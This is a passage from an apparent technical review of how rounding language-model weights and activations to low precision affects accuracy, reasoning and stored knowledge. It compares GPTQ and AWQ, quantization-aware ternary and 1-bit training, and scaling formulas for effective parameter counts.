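The 8-bit columns show results for a floating-point format that rounds both the weights and the activations, the numbers passed between layers. The 4-bit columns show results for integer weights from GPTQ with 16-bit activations. With 8-bit integers for both weights and activations, the 70-billion-parameter model lost 1.2 points on the harder tests, slightly more than it lost with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Describing a result only as "8-bit" or "4-bit" can therefore mislead readers about the effect of rounding the weights, because rounding the activations may cause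 more of the loss.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the settings. An earlier study had reported a drop of 10 points for the largest model with 8-bit integers, which Kurtić and colleagues reduced to 0.7 by tuning the procedure. At 4 bits, using random tokens as the sample text lowered accuracy, so they switched to real questions and answers. GPTQ and AWQ were nearly tied on the academic benchmarks, but on open-ended tasks such as writing code, GPTQ led by 2.9 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.8 at 70 billion.

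Later studies also find that rounding to 8 bits loses little accuracy. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* pools results for five 8-bit models, which all scored within 0.77 points of their 16-bit versions on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that most 8-bit versions stayed within 2.5% of full precision, and *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) describes the loss from 8-bit GPTQ as negligible in all five models it tested.

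Results at 4 bits are less consistent. In the pooled results, models lost 0.43 to 1.43 points on MMLU and up to about 4 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *Towards Green AI*, AWQ often stayed within 2.5 or 5% of full precision, but five other 4-bit methods, including GPTQ, lost substantially more on most tasks. The clinical study found large losses in only some models.

Better rounding can recover part of the loss. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) rounded weights to 4 bits and activations to 8. One 7-billion-parameter model kept 95.4% of its original accuracy with nearest rounding and 98.6% with an optimised method. A poor 4-bit score may therefore reflect the rounding method more than the precision the model needs.

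### Long chains of reasoning

Models that write out a long solution before answering have more opportunities to go wrong. If rounding changes the most likely token at 8% of positions, as Chen and colleagues found on school mathematics, a 1,000-token solution contains about 80 such changes. Most are probably harmless, such as a switch between two phrasings, but a wrong digit can make the answer wrong.

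Studies disagree on how much rounding to 4 bits harms reasoning models. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested such models on competition mathematics, science questions and programming, and found little or no loss with 4-bit weights. With 3-bit weights in groups of 128, Llama-based reasoning models of 8 and 70 billion parameters lost over 7%. By contrast, *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that 4-bit GPTQ clearly lowered a reasoning model's scores on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions, and that letting the model reason for longer didn't make up for the loss.

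Model size and problem difficulty explain some of the disagreement. In *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025), low-bit rounding reduced performance more for smaller models than for larger ones, and more on competition problems than on school problems. Even on the school problems, the average drop was 7.16%.

Rounding tends to flatten a model's predictions. *ReQAT* (2026) examined more than 1.5 million tokens that models generated while reasoning. Rounding to 4-bit floating point lowered the probability of the most likely token and made the alternatives more likely. This increased the chance of a wrong symbol where a model had been confident, usually on digits and symbols, and could change the preferred token where it had been uncertain, often on connecting words between steps.

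These changes can also make solutions longer. According to *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), words that reopen a question, such as "Wait", are two to four times more likely to be among the top 20 candidates at positions where the model is uncertain than at positions where it is confident. Rounding noise can cause the model to choose one of these words and start an unnecessary line of reasoning. Discouraging these words reduced the extra length and the errors.

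### Three bits, two bits and collapse

Ren and colleagues made the most detailed recent measurements below 4 bits. They compared several rounding methods with their own format, BitShare, in which the less important weights in a group share some of their low-order digits. By varying the amount of sharing, they could test fractional numbers of bits per weight and find the number at which each model's perplexity reached twice its 16-bit value. The GPTQ runs in this table include clipping. All bit counts include scales and zero points but exclude the embeddings and output layer, which stayed at 16 bits.

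| Model | Perplexity at 16 bits | GPTQ, 3.15 bits | GPTQ, 2.14 bits | BitShare, 2.16 bits | Bits per weight where perplexity doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5.47 | 5.96 | 10.37 | 10.11 | 2.02 |
| Llama-2 13B | 4.88 | 5.33 | 7.41 | 6.70 | 1.72 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.32 | 3.66 | 5.15 | 4.71 | 1.61 |
| Llama-3 8B | 5.75 | 6.88 | 21.22 | 13.29 | 2.30 |
| Llama-3 70B | 2.85 | 4.58 | 45.13 | 9.45 | 2.91 |

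Doubling the perplexity adds one bit per token to the code length, since $\log_2 2 = 1$, and halves the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens. This is severe damage, far beyond what the benchmark studies found at 4 bits, so the last column doesn't show how few bits a model needs to work well.

Ren and colleagues found that, until perplexity reaches about three times its original value, each bit removed multiplies the rise in loss by a roughly constant factor. That factor is 4.9 when all the models are fitted with one shared slope, and ranges from 2.5 for Llama-3 70B to 7.2 for Llama-2 7B when each is fitted separately. The curvature formula predicts a factor of 4, which is about the right size even though errors this large are well outside the range where the formula should be reliable.

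At 2 bits, tiny numerical differences can change a model's perplexity. When Ren and colleagues moved the calculation to another type of graphics processor, which rounds some intermediate results differently, the perplexity of Llama-2 7B fell from 10.53 to 8.78. The input statistics for one early matrix differed by less than one part in a million, yet GPTQ gave 0.16% of that matrix's weights different codes. Across five runs on the same type of processor with different sample texts or orderings, perplexity ranged from 8.91 to 10.53. On the fitted slope, that range corresponds to about 0.15 bits per weight.

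The difference between Llama-2 13B and 70B is therefore too small to take seriously, but the differences between Llama-2 and Llama-3 are large enough to matter. Llama-3 70B needs 1.3 bits more per weight than Llama-2 70B to stay below twice its original perplexity. All these points apply to one format, with sample text and test text both from Wikipedia. A codebook or retraining might lower them. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports 92.2% on a set of 500 competition problems for an 8-billion-parameter model retrained to use no more than 2.6 bits per parameter.

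### Why longer-trained models tolerate less

Llama 3 had far more training than Llama 2, about 15 trillion tokens against 2 trillion. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, had already proposed that more training data makes a model harder to round. They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded them with GPTQ and fitted the rise in loss with

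$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-b/\gamma},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $b$ the number of bits per weight after rounding. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The two exponents on $D$ and $N$ came out similar, so what mainly matters is the number of tokens per parameter. The formula fitted the measurements well, with an $R^2$ of 0.97.

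As training data increases, the original model improves by less and less, but the damage from rounding keeps growing. Beyond some point, training on more data makes the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues observed this in their smallest models at low precision. They suggest this happens because a model trained on more data stores more information in its weights, so disturbing the weights destroys more.

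The Llama results fit this idea only in part, so the number of tokens per parameter can't be the whole explanation. Llama-2 70B was trained on about 29 tokens per parameter, Llama-2 13B on about 150, Llama-2 7B on about 290 and Llama-3 8B on about 1,900, and the doubling points rise in the same order. But Llama-3 70B had only about 210 tokens per parameter, fewer than Llama-2 7B, and it is by far the most sensitive of the five at this threshold.

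Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the learning rate matters more than the amount of training data. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training so that the model can settle into a better solution. Kumar and colleagues lowered it gradually over the whole run, so their experiments mixed the effect of more data with the effect of the learning rate schedule.

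To separate the two, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues examined saved copies of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. One of them, SmolLM3, kept a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. After an early rise, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed nearly flat while the learning rate was constant. When the learning rate began to fall, the damage rose sharply, by more than at any earlier stage.

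This doesn't rule out an effect of data, since quantization might still do more damage to a model trained for longer at a constant rate, even after the rate comes down. To test this, they trained a model with 160 million parameters and lowered the learning rate at different points, from about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. The final damage was similar in every case. When they repeated the experiments of Kumar and colleagues with this kind of schedule, the damage no longer grew with data at 160 million parameters, but it still grew slowly at 70 million. The schedule seems to explain most of the trend, though not all of it in the smallest models.

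The Pythia results of Urdshals and colleagues have the same problem. Pythia's learning rate also fell during training, so the growing need for precision may partly reflect the learning rate schedule and not only how much the models had learned.

Curvature may link the learning rate to the damage from rounding. In the 160-million-parameter model, total curvature stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, closely following the rounding damage. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found the same timing in SmolLM 3B and Apertus 8B by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed.

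Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also compared models trained at different learning rates. In models trained at lower rates, rounding changed the weights less but raised the loss more, because the loss was steeper around the trained weights. This is further evidence that the size of the weight errors is a poor predictor of how much rounding raises the loss.

However, training a model specifically for a flatter solution has helped only a little so far. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) tested methods that penalise a steep loss around the current weights. With one optimiser, 4-bit rounding raised perplexity by 10.96%, and these methods reduced the rise to 10.20% in the most favourable comparison. With another, the rise fell from 11.12% to about 10.4%, and with a third there was no benefit. Either these methods flatten the loss in directions that matter little for rounding,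 or curvature is only part of the cause.

The explanation Kumar and colleagues suggest could still be partly right, because a model also improves quickly while its learning rate falls, and it may be learning finer detail that needs more precise weights. But two experiments by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest that the extra sensitivity isn't always a result of the model being better. Peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave similar loss at full precision, yet the model trained at the higher rate degraded less when rounded. Averaging copies saved while the learning rate was constant gave a model that was worse at full precision than the models whose learning rate had been lowered, but better than all of them at 3 bits.

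## Training a model with few-bit weights

Post-training quantization rounds the weights after training, and at 2 bits per weight the resulting model is often useless. Quantization-aware training rounds them during training, so that the model can adjust to the effects of rounding. Researchers have used it to make language models whose weights take only two, three or four different values. These models usually perform somewhat worse than 16-bit models with the same number of weights, but they can outperform 16-bit models that use the same amount of memory.

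### Rounding during training

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight moved slightly. Rounding gets in the way of this. If 0.12 rounds to 0.1, then so does 0.121, so a slight movement has no effect on the loss and the gradient is zero. Quantization-aware training gets around the problem as follows:

1. Keep a high-precision copy $w$ of each weight.
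2. In the forward pass, round each copy to its nearest allowed value $\hat w$, and compute the outputs and the loss with $\hat w$.
3. In the backward pass, compute the gradient for $\hat w$ and use it as the gradient for $w$, as if the rounding were absent.
4. Update the copy.
5. When training ends, store the rounded weights and discard the copies.

The third step is known as the straight-through estimator. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, write it as a single substitution,

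$$w \leftarrow w + \mathrm{SG}(\hat w - w),$$

where SG tells the software to treat the part in brackets as a constant. The right-hand side equals $\hat w$, so the network uses the rounded weight, but its slope with respect to $w$ is 1.

Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and the copy of one weight is 0.1205, so the network uses 0.1. Each training step raises the copy by 0.001. After 29 steps the copy is 0.1495 and the network still uses 0.1. The 30th step takes the copy to 0.1505, which rounds to 0.2, so the network's weight changes only after all 30 updates have added up. Without a copy, rounding would have undone every step.

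The copy's low-order digits keep a running total of small updates rather than a more exact value for the weight. If the ideal value were 0.13, the gradient would push the copy up while the network used 0.1 and down while it used 0.2, so the copy would hover around 0.15 instead of settling at 0.13. Training needs this running total, but the finished model doesn't. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *pQuant*, give a similar reason for keeping 16-bit copies while training 1-bit models and discarding them afterwards. The need for extra digits during training may also be why Morris and colleagues found a slightly higher capacity in FP32.

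### Ternary weights from scratch

*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BitNet b1.58, the model that current ternary language models go back to, which was trained with rounding from the start. The method divides each weight matrix by the average absolute value of its entries and rounds each result to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. For the weights 0.11, −0.42, 0.07 and 0.70, the average absolute value is 0.325, and the rounded weights are 0, −1, 0 and 1. A layer then only has to add, subtract or ignore each input. If the unrounded weights follow a bell curve, about 31% of them round to 0 and the rest split evenly between −1 and 1, so the rounded weights use nearly all of the 1.58 bits that each can hold.

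Ma and colleagues compared BitNet with their own 16-bit models of the same sizes, training all of them on 100 billion tokens. The accuracy figures are averages over seven multiple-choice and yes/no tests.

| Parameters | Perplexity, 16 bits | Perplexity, ternary | Accuracy, 16 bits | Accuracy, ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 12.33 | 12.87 | 45.5 | 44.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.25 | 11.29 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
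| 3 billion | 10.04 | 9.91 | 49.7 | 50.2 |

Any ternary matrix can also be written in 16 bits, so the best 16-bit network of this design is at least as good as the best ternary one. Where the ternary model in the last row came out ahead, training of the 16-bit model must have missed a better solution, perhaps because the settings suited that model less well. *ParetoQ* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) objects that claims of parity with 16-bit models relied on baselines below current standards.

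### Converting a trained model

Liu and colleagues split a budget of 100 billion tokens between ordinary 16-bit training and then training with rounding. A model with 125 million parameters was most accurate when about 90% of the tokens went to ordinary training. Rounding from the start gave lower accuracy at every width from 1 to 4 bits.

They then converted Llama-3 8B. The table shows its average accuracy on five tests of common sense and basic science. Guessing would score about 35%. All the low-bit versions have one scale per channel.

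| Weights | Method | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | original model | 74.6 | 6.15 |
| 2 bits | GPTQ, no further training | 35.9 | 160 |
| 2 bits | training with rounding | 71.2 | 8.0 |
| Ternary | training with rounding | 69.0 | 8.6 |
| 1 bit | training with rounding | 64.1 | 9.5 |

GPTQ did much better at about 2 bits in the tests by Ren and colleagues, because each group of 128 weights had its own scale. Its perplexity of 21 was still far worse than the 8.0 here. The conversion took about 30 billion tokens, or 0.2% of what Llama 3 had already been trained on. At 3 and 4 bits, 10 billion tokens were enough to bring models close to their original accuracy, but at 2 bits and below they stopped improving before getting that close.

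(The 1-bit accuracy is doubtful. It includes a score of 47.1 on a test with two options per question, which is worse than tossing a coin, and a score on another test that is higher than the 2-bit model's. Some of these figures may be in the wrong columns.)

At these widths, results depend heavily on the details of the training method. A 2-bit weight, for example, can take the values −2, −1, 0 and 1, which include zero but only one positive value, or −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which are balanced around zero. The balanced set worked better. With changes like this, a ternary model with 600 million parameters scored higher than earlier ternary models with 3 billion. A poor result at low precision may therefore be due more to the training method than to the number of bits.

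### Low precision as a smaller model

Kumar and colleagues, whose formula for rounding damage appeared in the previous section, also proposed a way to compare models that differ in both size and precision. They treat a model with low-precision weights as if it were a smaller model at full precision. If it has $N$ weights of $P$ bits each, its effective parameter count is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,(1 - e^{-P/\gamma}),$$

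where $\gamma$ is a constant fitted to the data. At high precision the exponential is close to zero and every weight counts fully. The effective count then takes the place of $N$ in a standard formula for the loss after training on $D$ tokens,

$$L = A\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta} + E,$$

in which the first term falls as the model grows, the second falls as the data grow, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both are.

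Maskey and colleagues fitted this formula to models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters, trained on 8 to 50 billion tokens. They tested uniform values, which are evenly spaced, and k-means values, which a clustering algorithm places where the weights are densest. The k-means values gave a lower loss, with a $\gamma$ of 3.32, compared with 3.71 for uniform values. A k-means weight therefore counts as 0.72 of a full-precision weight at 4.25 bits, including the scales, and as 0.31 at 1.25 bits.

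In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated a separate multiplier for each bit width rather than assuming the multipliers follow a curve. They trained models with up to 800 million parameters, rounding the activations as well as the weights.

| Bits for weights and activations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective parameters per weight | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.02 |

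At 4 bits this almost matches the estimate by Maskey and colleagues, but at 1 and 2 bits it is far lower. Rounding the activations is probably the reason for much of the gap. When Panferov and colleagues rounded only the weights, 2 bits gave the lowest loss for a given model size in memory, and even 1 bit was competitive with 3.

A fixed multiplier implies that low precision reduces the effective parameter count by the same fraction in models of every size, but the evidence on this conflicts. The gap between ternary and 16-bit models closed as model size increased in the BitNet experiments, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that 1-bit models fell further behind 16-bit models as both grew. Under the formula, more data also always helps, but *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that too much training data makes a low-precision model worse, and that existing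 formulas fit floating-point training poorly.

### More weights or more bits

A fixed amount of memory can hold a few precise weights or many coarse ones. The best choice depends on whether resources are scarcer for training the model or for running it. Kumar and colleagues estimate that using 7 to 8 bits for weights, activations and attention together makes the best use of training compute. Panferov and colleagues favour 4 bits for running a finished model, assuming that the resources needed are proportional to $N \times P$, the number of parameters times the bits per parameter. They find that 4 bits gives 0.175 effective parameters per bit, compared with 0.143 at 3 bits and 0.128 at 8.

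If memory is the only constraint, the best width is even lower. In *1-Bit Wonder*, it is 2 bits with uniform values and 1 bit with k-means values at 8 gigabytes. The following figures, in billions, come from putting the paper's constants into its formulas, with scales included and 16 bits per weight for the embedding table and output layer.

| Nominal width | K-means: weights that fit | K-means: effective parameters | Uniform: weights that fit | Uniform: effective parameters |
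|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 32.8 | 10.3 | 32.8 | 9.4 |
| 2 bits | 20.3 | 10.0 | 24.0 | 9.4 |
| 4 bits | 11.9 | 8.6 | 12.2 | 8.2 |
| 8 bits | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 16 bits | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Weights of 1 and 2 bits perform almost equally well in both formats. With uniform values, which width does better depends on how one counts the scales. The "2-bit" uniform format is ternary, so more of its weights fit in the same memory. Both widths beat 8 and 16 bits by a much larger margin.

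However, the preference for few bits is built into the formula. If all the memory goes to weights of $P$ bits, the effective parameters per bit are $(1 - e^{-P/\gamma})/P$, which rises as $P$ falls, whatever the value of $\gamma$. Taken literally, the formula implies that a tenth of a bit per weight would be better still. Only the 16-bit embedding table and output layer can stop this trend, because they take up more memory as the model grows. The fit therefore can't establish that 1 or 2 bits is best, which has to be tested by training models.

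Maskey and colleagues trained three models of about 7.8 gigabytes each on the same 150 billion tokens of text, then gave each a short round of instruction training.

| Benchmark | 4 billion weights, 16 bits | 12 billion, 4 bits | 31 billion, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.2 | 49.2 | 50.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
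| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |

Both low-bit models beat the 16-bit model on all twelve benchmarks in the paper. The 1-bit model came first on nine and the 4-bit model on three, but many of the differences between them are small, such as 5 problems out of 164 on HumanEval. In multiple-choice tests during the main training, before instruction training, the 4-bit model matched or beat the 1-bit model. The effective counts, about 9.6 billion for the 1-bit model and 8.3 billion for the 4-bit model, also predict a close result.

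The 1-bit model also had the advantage of about 2.7 times as much training computation as the 4-bit model, because it has that many more weights and was trained on the same text. But it was trained on only 5 tokens per parameter, a handicap compared with 13 for the 4-bit model and about 1,900 for Llama-3 8B. Nobody has shown that the ranking would hold if both models were trained for as long as Llama-3 8B. The 1-bit model's layers use 1.25 bits per weight, but the whole model averages 2.0 bits per parameter because the embedding table and output layer take up about 40% of its memory.

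In *Variable Bit-width Quantization*, Ogilvy (2026) learned the precision of the weights during training. Each group of 64 weights could use 1, 2, 4 or 8 bits, and the training objective penalized the average number of bits. In a model of 58 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, 69% of the groups ended up at 1 bit, 21% at 2, 7% at 4 and 3.5% at 8. These shares average about 1.7 bits, although the paper gives 1.78. Precision varied even within a single matrix. In the output layer, the rows with the highest precision were mostly those for punctuation and common words such as "the".

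Using a fixed allocation based on this pattern, Ogilvy trained a model with 131 million parameters at an average of 1.82 bits each. It reached a perplexity of 4.2 and took up 29 megabytes, while a 16-bit model with 55 million parameters reached 4.4 and took up 109 megabytes. On web text, a few-bit model with 1.46 billion parameters matched a 16-bit model with 593 million, using about 3.7 times less storage. He expects his models to be worse than 16-bit models with the same number of parameters.

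A 16-bit model is a weak baseline in such comparisons, since many models lose little performance when rounded to 4 bits. At 4.25 bits per weight, the 55-million-parameter model would also take up about 29 megabytes, and the 593-million-parameter model would take up about as much as the larger model it was compared with. Ordinary 4-bit rounding could therefore account for most of the reported saving, unless these small models lose a lot of performance when rounded. Comparisons with other low-bit models are more informative. Liu and colleagues found that a 2-bit model with a billion parameters scored 1.8 points higher than a 4-bit model with 600 million, and took up slightly less memory.

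Developers have released large models with low-precision weights, though mostly not at the lowest precisions. Maskey and colleagues cite Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 as a leading model that uses 4-bit integers. According to Ogilvy, Apple's on-device model mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights, averages 3.7 bits per weight and matches its uncompressed version. He also mentions Bonsai, a family of open 1-bit and ternary models with up to 8 billion parameters, whose developers used quantization-aware training. Neither paper tested these models, so their release is evidence that developers considered them good enough, but not of how much rounding reduced their performance.

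### Whether it is the same solution

Quantizing Llama-3 8B to 2 bits with GPTQ reduced it to guessing, but further training at 2 bits brought it back to within 3.4 points of the original. GPTQ therefore failed because it hadn't found good 2-bit weights near the 16-bit ones, not because 2 bits per weight were too few for these tests. Rounding stays close to one trained solution, while quantization-aware training can move away from it. When this training succeeds, it shows that a good network with coarse weights exists and that gradient descent can find it, although a similar loss doesn't guarantee that the network has kept the same facts.

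Training with few-bit weights may produce a different network from the one that 16-bit training finds. Liu and colleagues compared a model's weights before and after conversion to few-bit weights. At 3 and 4 bits, the total change was 10 to 20% of the original weights' total size, and at 2 bits or fewer, about 40%. They conclude that training at 3 or 4 bits makes small corrections to the original solution, whereas training at 2 bits or fewer builds new representations.

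The measurements don't settle this. In their main experiments, the models with 2 bits or fewer trained for three times as many steps at twice the initial learning rate, so their weights had more opportunity to move. The allowed values are also further apart at 2 bits. With the evenly spaced values from the previous section, a change of 40% is about a fifth of a 2-bit step, while 10 to 20% is between a quarter and a half of a 4-bit step. Relative to the values available to them, the 2-bit weights may have moved less. (Liu and colleagues let training choose the scales, so their actual steps differ from these.)

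Zhang, Liu and colleagues estimated how much damage setting each weight to zero would do if the other weights could compensate. In one layer of a 16-bit Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a small share of the weights mattered far more than the rest. In the same layer of a 1-bit model of that size, all the weights mattered about equally. The researchers suggest that this evenness limits 1-bit models, and they report that a model with 4 to 5% of its parameters stored in 8 bits each had a perplexity 32% below that of the best earlier 1-bit methods. But their measure of importance is proportional to the square of the weight, and every weight in a 1-bit matrix has the same magnitude, so some of the evenness comes from the format rather than from what the network learned.

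Kumar and colleagues found that models trained at lower precision lost less performance when their weights were later rounded further, even though their smaller effective size should have made them more fragile. Training with rounding evidently steers a network towards weights that tolerate rounding, which nothing in ordinary 16-bit training favours.

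## Checking which knowledge is lost at low precision

A model can lose many facts without much change in its average loss. Suppose that one token in 200 depends on a stored fact, such as a date or a surname, and that rounding raises the loss on those tokens from 0.1 to 3. The probability of the right answer falls from about 90% to 5%, but the average loss rises by only 0.0145 and perplexity by 1.5%. The damage may not show in benchmark scores either, because many benchmarks are multiple-choice and gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. The alternative is to test for the facts directly.

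### Full models at 8 and 4 bits

Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of their trained biography models with GPTQ, using 1,000 biographies as the sample text. At 8 bits, capacity stayed the same, even in models holding 2 bits per parameter, but at 4 bits it fell to about 0.7 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 27 million parameters that had stored all 55 bits about each of a million people would keep about 19 bits per person.

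A storage limit can't explain the drop, since a 4-bit weight has room for twice the 2 bits that these models stored per weight. GPTQ may have failed to find good 4-bit weights, as it failed to find good 2-bit ones for Llama-3 8B. The drop may also reflect how full the models were, because a model that has used all its capacity may depend on fairly precise values in most of its weights, whereas a half-full one could tolerate more error. Both explanations could be true, but Allen-Zhu and Li lean towards the first. They note that the result applies to one software package and suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training.

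"Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" infers from its 8-bit result that language models can use more than a quarter of the theoretical limit, because its best models stored slightly more than 2 bits of knowledge per 8-bit weight. It concludes that the knowledge must be packed very compactly across all the layers. The calculation supports a weaker claim, that 8 bits per weight are enough for everything the biography test measures. It doesn't show how many of those 8 bits the models need.

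### Counting facts in models trained at low precision

In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested whether rounding during training preserves more facts. They trained GPT-2-style models of roughly 2.5, 10, 25 and 50 million parameters from scratch on the same kind of biographies, at 16, 8, 4 and 3 bits and with ternary weights. All the low-bit versions used 4 bits for the embedding table and the output layer, so the ternary models were not ternary throughout. Each dataset contained 2.25 bits of information per parameter, slightly more than a model can store, and each model had 1,000 exposures to every person.

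The table shows retention, which is each low-bit model's capacity divided by that of the 16-bit model of the same size. The last row compares perplexity.

| Weights | 2.5 million parameters | 10 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 4 bits | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 3 bits | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Ternary | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
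| Perplexity of the ternary model relative to 16 bits | 1.39× | 1.41× | 1.58× | 2.88× |

At 25 million parameters, the ternary model's perplexity was about 1.6 times that of the 16-bit model, but its measured capacity was 11 times lower. At 50 million parameters the capacity was 17 times lower. Perplexity did give some warning there, because it nearly tripled. (The abstract's figure of 1.4 to 1.6 covers only the three smaller sizes.)

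Individual entries in the table are less reliable than the overall pattern. The 8-bit, 4-bit and 3-bit results at 50 million parameters come from one training run each, so the 3-bit model's lead over the 4-bit one may well be due to chance. Retention at the smallest size is hard to compare with retention at the larger sizes, because even the 16-bit model was far from storing its whole dataset and because the embedding table and output layer made up nearly two fifths of the parameters.

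### Why ternary models scored so low

Retention fell sixfold as the model grew, even though the number of people grew in proportion, which kept the number of weights per person roughly constant. If the only problem were that ternary weights couldn't hold enough, retention should have been about the same at every size.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar therefore trained the two larger ternary models on only 371,000 people, instead of 1.12 million and 1.96 million. Retention rose to 0.49 at 25 million parameters and 0.78 at 50 million. Part of this rise occurred because the 16-bit models used for comparison also had less to store. But the ternary models also stored more in absolute terms. At 25 million parameters, the ternary model held about 9.7 million bits of measured knowledge when trained on 371,000 people, and 4.2 million when trained on 1.12 million people.

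During training, the ternary models with 25 million parameters first reached about 0.34 bits per parameter on the larger dataset, then lost more than half of that. Training four times longer gave the same result.

The learning rate determined when the collapse occurred. In the standard schedule, it falls gradually from 0.0005 to 0.00005 over the whole run. Paudel and Sheshappanavar took models that had not yet collapsed and held the learning rate constant at values between 0.0001 and 0.0002. All eight runs collapsed after 170 to 410 further exposures, so training at these rates was enough to cause the collapse without any further decline in the rate. Returning collapsed models to 0.0005 for 250 exposures didn't restore their capacity.

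To pass through the dangerous range quickly, the researchers kept the learning rate at its peak for the first 90% of training and lowered it only in the last 10%. This multiplied ternary capacity by 2.7 at 25 million parameters and by 4.3 at 50 million. The next table gives bits per parameter for the 25-million-parameter models, alongside the result for a finished 16-bit model rounded with GPTQ.

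| Weights | GPTQ after training | Rounding during training, gradual decline | Rounding during training, late decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4 bits | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The 16-bit models reached 1.72 with the gradual decline and 1.64 with the late one, so the late decline helped only the low-bit models.

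The 4-bit row shows that a network with 4-bit weights can hold at least 1.23 bits per parameter. This is nearly nine times what GPTQ preserved in Allen-Zhu and Li's models, so the rounding method accounts for most of their loss. With the late decline, models at every precision from ternary to 8 bits used between a fifth and a third of the bits in their stored weights, while the 16-bit model used a tenth.

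Nearest rounding and AWQ did no better than GPTQ, and below 4 bits all the post-training methods tested scored exactly zero. A zero doesn't prove that the weights hold no information, because Paudel and Sheshappanavar replace negative scores with zero, so a model that gives confident wrong answers gets the same score as one that has learned nothing. They also didn't test methods that learn their own codebook. Their 4-bit GPTQ result of 0.14 is far below the 0.7 that Allen-Zhu and Li found with a different implementation, so the details of the procedure evidently matter a great deal.

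### One unlearned month

The collapse affected only the month of birth. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that 11 collapsed copies of the 25-million-parameter model had barely changed in their losses on names, cities, universities, majors, and days and years of birth. None of the ternary models had learned the month. They predicted it no better than chance, as did the 16-bit models at the two larger sizes.

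The damage was in the output layer, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a longer row can get a more extreme score. In one run, the average length of the rows for the 12 months grew from 18.5 to 41.7, while the other rows shrank slightly. The highest score for any month rose from 431 to 11,879. Scores that large can put nearly all the probability on one month, so the model became confident in wrong answers while still choosing the month at random.

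To test whether the unlearned month caused the collapse, they changed the data:

- Removing the month prevented the collapse, and so did making it follow from the person's first name, so that the model could learn it.
- Moving the date to the end of the biography made no difference.
- Replacing the date with an arbitrary tag that had 12 possible values brought the low scores back.
- Giving the month 200 possible values instead of 12 prevented the collapse. The model now had more to gain from learning the month, and partly did so.

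Cutting the output layer's learning rate to a tenth also prevented the collapse, with the original data and the usual schedule. One of the three 16-bit models with 50 million parameters failed in a similar way, on names instead of months. These results are good evidence that the collapse came from unstable training rather than a limit on what ternary weights can store, since a storage limit wouldn't disappear when the data contained more to learn.

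But they also cast doubt on the retention figures of 0.09 and 0.06. The capacity formula sums the losses on all of a person's attributes, so one very bad prediction can cancel the credit for what the model has stored about the others. Guessing the birth month at random gives a loss of 3.6 bits. In one collapsed model, the loss on the month was 13.1 bits per person, and the combined score for the six attributes fell below zero and was counted as zero. The model's remaining 0.12 bits per parameter almost exactly match the contribution from its knowledge of names. Yet the model got the birth year right for 38% of people, compared with 32% for a model that hadn't collapsed.

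The collapse doesn't appear with a different estimator, from Morris and colleagues, which compares the loss on people in the training data with the loss on new people. With this estimator, a collapsed model scored 0.567 and an intact one 0.557, and the better schedule raised capacity at 25 million parameters by a factor of 1.2 rather than 2.7. Paudel and Sheshappanavar acknowledge that it is unsettled how much of the measured collapse is lost knowledge.

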